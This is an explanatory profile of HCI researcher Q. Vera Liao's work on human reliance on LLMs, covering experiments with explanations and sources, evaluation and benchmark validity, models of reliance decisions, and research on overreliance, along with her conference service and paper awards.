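They began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 attempts, and participants adopted the wrong answer in nine of those. They were about as confident in these nine answers as in the correct ones they adopted. Nine of the 16 participants thought that ChatGPT's explanations described, at least to some extent, how it had arrived at its answers. Three participants with a good knowledge of LLMs firmly rejected this.

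For the main experiment, 308 people on Prolific each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional LLM called Theta. The researchers had written Theta's responses in advance with GPT-4o and taken links to sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each participant saw both right and wrong answers in four formats: with an explanation, with three links, with both, and with neither. The table gives the share of participants' final answers that were correct.

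| Theta's answer | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

Which format is best overall depends on how often the AI is right. If *a* is the share of its answers that are right, then:

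Overall accuracy = *a* × accuracy when the AI is right + (1 − *a*) × accuracy when it is wrong

Given the figures in the table, adding an explanation to the sources improves results when *a* is above about 57% and worsens them when it is below. This assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI, which the experiment did not test. Even so, the calculation weakens the case for removing explanations from today's LLMs, which answer most ordinary factual questions correctly. That case is stronger where a single mistake could do serious harm.

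Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this gap may reflect other differences between those who did and those who didn't. The links were genuine and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that bad ones might only make a wrong answer look more credible. Links had made no difference to one-sided querying in the chat search experiment, but a link can more easily settle a factual question than make someone curious about opposing views.

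Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions came from only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest software that finds and highlights contradictions, which readers might need because people accepted most of the wrong answers even when the explanations were contradictory.

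### Evaluation and the socio-technical gap

Liao's research on evaluation began with the question of who test results are for. In 2000, the HCI researcher Mark Ackerman described a socio-technical gap between what formal computer systems can do and what people need in varied social settings. In a talk abstract for Georgia Tech's *Interactive Computing Spring Seminar*, Liao describes computational systems as following "precision, formalization, and abstraction", and human needs as "contextual, fluid, and nuanced". She and Bashir also discussed the gap early in their interview.

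Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, argue that the gap matters more when many products depend on the same few models. A weakness in one model can then affect all the products built on it. People choosing a model need to know whether it will meet their users' needs, and they may not be able to learn this from a score on a general test.

They ask evaluators to consider two kinds of realism. Context realism means that the test resembles the situation in which people will use the model. Human requirement realism means that it measures what matters to those people. If a hospital wants a model to summarise patient records, a test that compares summaries of news articles with published highlights has little of either. Using patient records would improve context realism, and checking whether doctors can find the facts they need would improve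 human requirement realism.

Realistic tests are expensive, and a test designed for one hospital may reveal little about another use. Liao and Xiao accept this trade-off and borrow a scheme from Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim that ranges from real users doing real tasks, to people doing simplified tasks, to automatic measures without people. They consider cheaper tests acceptable if evaluators know which need each test is meant to measure and what it leaves out. To make this practical, researchers would first have to identify the typical uses of LLMs and what people require in each. It is still unclear whether a manageable list could cover such varied uses.

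The experiments with Kim fall in the middle of this scale. Real people made the decisions, but the questions and responses were prepared in advance, and the participants had no personal stake in the result.

Benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, should measure what their designers say they measure. Liao worked on this problem with Blodgett, Olteanu, Xiao and others in *ECBD* (Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design, 2024). The framework adapts a method from educational testing, where a designer has to show that students' answers are evidence of the ability being tested. It divides benchmark design into five parts to examine how each contributes to evidence about a model's abilities.

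The team applied the framework to BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, and to SuperGLUE and HELM, which each combine several kinds of task. The benchmarks' documentation described choices of data and scoring more often than it justified them, and the designers had rarely gathered evidence that the tests were valid. This leaves users with little basis for deciding what the scores mean, though it does not prove that the scores are wrong. The team had not yet tested whether the framework helps people build better benchmarks or understand their results, and proposed studies with benchmark creators and users to find out.

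## University of Michigan since 2025: research on reliance, service and honours

When Liao became an associate professor at the University of Michigan in 2025, Michigan Engineering described her aim as bringing human-centred perspectives to emerging AI technologies to make them safer and more trustworthy. According to *Q. Vera Liao*, a profile from MIDAS, the university's data and AI institute, she sees explanations, communication of uncertainty and sound evaluation as ways to keep people in control of AI and help them trust it appropriately.

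Her course for autumn 2025 was CSE 594, on human-AI interaction and systems. Its topics included user experience, collaboration between people and AI, and responsible AI, and students were to design, build and evaluate their own systems, according to the University of Michigan's *CSE welcomes six new faculty*.

In the same year, Liao reviewed research on reliance in a workshop talk and in a position paper with 16 co-authors. Both addressed how to measure reliance on an LLM when a question has no single correct answer. She had avoided this problem in her Microsoft experiments by using questions with one right answer.

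### How researchers measure reliance

Liao, in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, began with four possible results when a person receives an AI output:

| | Person adopts it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Good output** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Bad output** | Overreliance | Appropriate non-reliance |

Most experiments treat "good" as "correct" and let people only accept or reject the output. Researchers can then express overreliance as a probability, where the vertical bar means "given that":

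Overreliance = P(agree with AI | AI incorrect)

They measure appropriate reliance in the same way, but over the cases where the AI is right. Underreliance is the remaining share, where people reject the AI's right answer.

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Appropriate reliance is 90%, underreliance is 10% and overreliance is 60%. The person ends up with 80 correct answers, the same as the AI alone, because they rejected eight right answers and caught eight wrong ones. Researchers hope for complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone, but in this example an underreliance rate of 10% is enough to prevent it.

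Agreement is also an imperfect sign of reliance, since a person may have reached the same answer independently. To separate the two, researchers can ask for an answer before showing the AI's:

Switch fraction = P(switch to the AI's answer | first answer differed from it)

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy used a version of this measure in their 2020 experiment on confidence scores. A drawback of the measure is that people who must commit to an answer first may think harder than they would in ordinary use.

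### Why reliance is hard to correct

Liao concluded from earlier HCI research that features meant to reduce overreliance often work badly and sometimes backfire. Ming Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that telling people a model's accuracy changed how much they relied on it, but the effect weakened once they had seen the model perform. In a 2023 study by Gaole He and colleagues, neither stating a model's accuracy nor explaining the figure with analogies helped people distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. An overall accuracy figure is the same for every case, so people cannot use it to tell which output to doubt.

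Explanations concern individual cases, but those that list a prediction's most important features have also failed to make reliance more appropriate, and some have increased overreliance. People benefit from an explanation only if they notice a sign of error in it. Liao pointed out that they may lack the motivation or ability to do so, and the explanation then mainly justifies the output.

Reliance also varies with the person and the situation. Expertise and self-confidence reduce it, so overconfident people may reject good advice. People who know little about AI rely on it more, especially when the interface makes it look capable. How people use an explanation depends on how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and how they react to seeing the AI make a mistake depends on the stakes.

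### A model of the decision

To bring these influences together, Liao presented a model from research by Wang, Lu and Yin and by Guo and colleagues. It compares the expected utility (EU), or average payoff, of relying on the AI with that of relying on oneself:

EU(rely) = Pm·R − (1 − Pm)·L

EU(not rely) = Ph·R − (1 − Ph)·L

Pm is the person's estimate of the probability that the model is correct, and Ph is their estimate of the probability that they themselves are correct. R is the reward for a correct decision, and L is the loss from a wrong one.

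For example, suppose someone thinks the AI has an 80% chance of being right and that they have a 70% chance on their own. A correct decision gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 2. The expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 if they rely on the AI and 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 if they don't, so they rely on it. If the AI's true chance of being right is only 60%, the expected payoff of relying on it is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, and the person has overrelied because they overestimated the AI.

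In Liao's account, inappropriate reliance comes from errors or noise in Pm, Ph, R or L. Knowledge of AI affects a person's initial Pm, and explanations or confidence scores then change it, although someone short of time may barely process them. Self-confidence affects Ph. Researchers often overlook that Ph can change too, and Liao cited evidence that an AI's errors and uncertainty can lower people's self-confidence. This could make a warning less effective. For example, if an expression of doubt lowers Pm from 0.8 to 0.65 but also lowers Ph from 0.7 to 0.6, the person still relies on the AI.

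Liao also listed stakes and tolerance of risk among the influences on reliance, through R and L. But subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

EU(rely) − EU(not rely) = (Pm − Ph) × (R + L)

If R and L are positive and the same for both options, the better option depends only on whether Pm is greater than Ph. Higher stakes then widen the gap between the options without changing which is better. Higher stakes can change the choice in two situations.

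- **The payoffs differ between the options.** A doctor might face more blame for following a wrong AI than for making the same mistake alone. If the loss from relying on a wrong answer rises from 2 to 4 in the example, relying is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. The doctor does better not to rely, even though they think the AI is more accurate.
- **The choice is noisy.** People don't always choose the option they think is better, but may do so more often when the gap is large. Under a common formula, the chance of relying is 1 / (1 + e^−gap). The original gap of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of relying, and ten times the stakes give 95%. If the person has overestimated the AI, higher stakes then make overreliance more likely.

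The usual measure of overreliance can be high even when a person makes the best choice under the model, so a high rate doesn't prove poor judgement. If the estimates of 80% and 70% are accurate and the person can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, the best policy is to accept every answer. That includes all the wrong ones, so measured overreliance is 100%. To lower the rate without losing correct answers, people need information that distinguishes one case from another.

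Liao hoped such models would eventually predict when someone is likely to rely on AI inappropriately, so that a system could intervene only then. That would require estimating Pm and Ph during ordinary use, when people rarely state either.

### Reliance on a cover letter

People can do more with an LLM's output than accept or reject it. They can take one paragraph of a draft, edit the draft heavily, or keep only a theme that gave them an idea. They may also go through many rounds of requests and revisions. Liao asked how researchers could measure all this with a method that works for different kinds of task and doesn't track everything a user does.

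A good output is also harder to define. Liao's example was a job seeker who asks an LLM to write a cover letter. The applicant wants the letter to be persuasive and coherent. Employers want it to be factual and may want to know whether an AI wrote it. Competing applicants care whether using an LLM is fair. The letter can be good for the applicant but bad for the employer, so judging whether the applicant's reliance is appropriate requires deciding whose interests count.

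Liao called this a possible "wicked problem", one where people's values conflict and there may be no single correct resolution. She proposed defining appropriate reliance separately for each context, according to the values of the people affected. This makes the disagreement explicit, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each group.

### The position paper on overreliance

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) calls on AI researchers to make overreliance a central concern. The paper came out in September 2025 and was revised in May 2026. Its 17 authors include Liao, her Microsoft collaborator Sunnie Kim, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI, and Merlin Stein and Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute.

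They define overreliance as relying on an LLM beyond its warranted capabilities, which includes accepting a wrong answer or inappropriately handing it a decision. The immediate risks include errors, as when lawyers unknowingly cited six cases in a court brief that an LLM had invented. Over time, people might lose skills, and organisations that use the same models might share the same weaknesses or produce increasingly similar work.

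Calculators have also weakened people's arithmetic, but Ibrahim and colleagues consider that loss less worrying because arithmetic is a narrow skill and calculators are highly reliable. LLMs are less reliable and could weaken broad abilities such as critical reasoning, which people need to judge the LLM. Better models would remove the difference in reliability, but the abilities at risk would still be broader than arithmetic.

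For evidence of harm, the team used 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Three LLMs judged whether each incident involved people relying on AI without adequate checking, and the team counted an incident only when all three agreed that it did. The yearly count rose between 2015 and 2025. These incidents show that the problem occurs, but the rise does not show that each use of an LLM has become riskier, because the data cover all kinds of AI and the increase may reflect wider use or more reporting.

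#### New ways to measure it

Existing measures mostly assume a single decision with a known answer. One exception is the weight of advice, which applies to numerical estimates:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 100, sees the AI's figure of 140 and settles on 130, the weight is 30/40, or 0.75. But this measure does not work for a conversation or an essay, so Ibrahim and colleagues suggest three changes.

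1. **Measure degrees of reliance.** Researchers could compare a user's final text with the LLM's draft, by counting edits or calculating how similar the two are in meaning. In a long conversation, they could follow whether an early suggestion keeps influencing later decisions.
2. **Judge outcomes.** Where no answer is correct, researchers could ask whether the person achieved their goal and whether their well-being suffered. For advice, they might need to wait days or weeks to find out.
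3. **Collect other signs.** These include whether people open sources, ask follow-up questions, feel more confident than they should, or learn less from the task.

The second proposal is the most ambitious and has the least settled definition. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that overreliance could mean relying on the LLM and not achieving the desired outcome, and underreliance could mean failing without the LLM when relying on it was the only way to succeed. Only the definition of underreliance considers what would have happened otherwise. An applicant who sends an excellent AI-written letter and loses the job to a better-qualified rival would therefore count as having overrelied, even if their own letter would have done no better. Comparing the outcome with what people achieve without the LLM would fix this. It would not settle Liao's question of whose outcome matters, since a misleading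 letter that wins an interview achieves the applicant's goal at the employer's expense.

#### Ways to reduce it

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend changes to models, interfaces and education. Developers could stop rewarding unjustified confidence and train models to express uncertainty accurately. Interfaces could require an extra click or show a warning before an important decision, or drop typing indicators that make software seem human. Users could learn about typical failures and get plain summaries of test results, because few people know what a benchmark score of 85% means for them.

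These are reasonable things to test, but Liao's talk is a reason for caution because several similar features failed when researchers tried them. An extra click also slows people down when the AI is right, so it can improve decisions only if the mistakes it prevents matter more than the time people lose and the good advice they miss.

#### Objections and replies

Ibrahim and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that there is little evidence of widespread harm from overreliance on LLMs. They reply that researchers lack valid ways to measure it, and that waiting would be dangerous when harms such as the loss of skills develop slowly. This is a good argument for measuring overreliance but a weaker one for burdensome countermeasures, because without valid measurements the problem could still turn out to be small.

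Another objection is that the problem will fade as AI improves. The authors answer that mistakes become harder to notice when outputs are more convincing, and that law and society will still require human oversight. The effect on the number of accepted mistakes depends on two quantities:

Share of all answers that are wrong and accepted = share that are wrong × overreliance

If an AI is wrong 20% of the time and people accept 60% of its mistakes, 12% of its answers are accepted mistakes. If a better AI is wrong 2% of the time and people accept 95% of its mistakes, that falls to 1.9%. People overrely more on the better AI, in that they accept a larger proportion of its mistakes, but they accept far fewer mistakes in total. The authors' reply therefore works best if people respond to better AI by letting it make more decisions, or more dangerous ones.

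The remaining objection is that the real causes of overreliance are institutional, so technical fixes will achieve little. Ibrahim and colleagues agree that regulation matters, but argue that regulators need measurements to know where overreliance occurs. They add that user education has limited effect if products encourage overreliance.

#### Measuring requests when no answer is correct

Three of Liao's co-authors on the position paper later took a different approach in a study without Liao. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) looks at personal questions, such as whether to quit a job, and classifies what people ask an LLM to do instead of judging its answers. A person who wants to be told what to do uses it as a "decision-maker", while one who asks for possible approaches uses it as a "strategist". The LLM can also be an "editor" that helps with the user's own text, or a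 "ghostwriter" that supplies the text, as Liao's applicant asked it to do.

Requests that left the judgement to an LLM became more common between 2023 and 2026 in a set of 68,000 prompts from public collections. The team found a similar trend in 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, who underestimated how often they made such requests. Many were surprised or dissatisfied when they saw the results. In another dataset, of 95,000 prompts from 1,015 people, these requests were more common when the LLM was biased towards a particular perspective.

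This method doesn't require defining a correct answer and can be applied to real conversations. But researchers can't tell from a request what the person does with the reply, and someone may ask for a decision only to see how they feel about it. Cheng and colleagues did not directly measure the harms to autonomy and relationships that they feared.

### CHI 2026 and other service

Liao was one of four papers chairs for CHI 2026, held in Barcelona in April, with Alessandro Bozzon, Thomas Kosch and Xiaojuan Ma. The track received 6,730 complete submissions, 34% more than in 2025 and 66% more than in 2024, according to Mayer, Freeman and Zaga (2025), in *Insights Into the Papers Track First Round Outcomes*. After the first round, the committee invited revisions of 2,603 papers and received 2,576. It accepted 1,702, or 25.3% of the original submissions.

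To cope with the numbers, the chairs added Assisted Desk Reject, a step that let senior reviewers and chairs jointly reject a paper without sending it to outside reviewers if it was out of scope or far from acceptable. Bozzon, Kosch and colleagues (2026) reported in *Papers Chairs' Welcome* that the workload was still high. The committee had 1,203 members, including 1,110 associate chairs, who act as senior reviewers. They and more than 4,900 other reviewers wrote over 23,600 reviews and summaries. The chairs described reviewer fatigue as a continuing problem for the conference.

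Her earlier roles include:

- **2021:** co-chair for demonstrations at CSCW, the ACM conference on cooperative work and social computing, as listed in CSCW's *Organizing Committee*.
- **2023:** one of 13 area chairs for human factors at FAccT, the ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Her Microsoft colleagues Alexandra Olteanu and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan were also in the group.
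- **During her Microsoft years (2021 to 2025):** co-editor-in-chief of Springer's HCI book series, and member of the editorial boards of the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* and *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems*. Her Microsoft biography lists these posts without starting dates.

She has also often served as a senior reviewer for CHI, CSCW, FAccT and IUI, a conference on intelligent user interfaces.

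### Paper awards

Liao's Best Paper award at CHI 2024 was for *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma and colleagues' study of chat search and one-sided questions. Microsoft also listed the paper among the winners in its review of the conference.

Three other papers received honourable mentions:

- ***Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts***, at the 2022 AAAI Conference on Human Computation and Crowdsourcing. Liao wrote this paper on the evaluation of explainable AI with Yunfeng Zhang, Ronny Luss, Finale Doshi-Velez and Amit Dhurandhar, and Microsoft lists the award.
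- ***As Confidence Aligns***, at CHI 2025. Jingshu Li led this study of how an AI's confidence affects people's confidence in themselves, and its award appears in Microsoft's list of publications.
- ***Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models***, also at CHI 2025. Kim, the first author, announced the award for this experiment on explanations and sources in a post that appears on Liao's Bluesky feed.

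The University of Michigan also credits her with paper awards at IUI, but does not name the papers.
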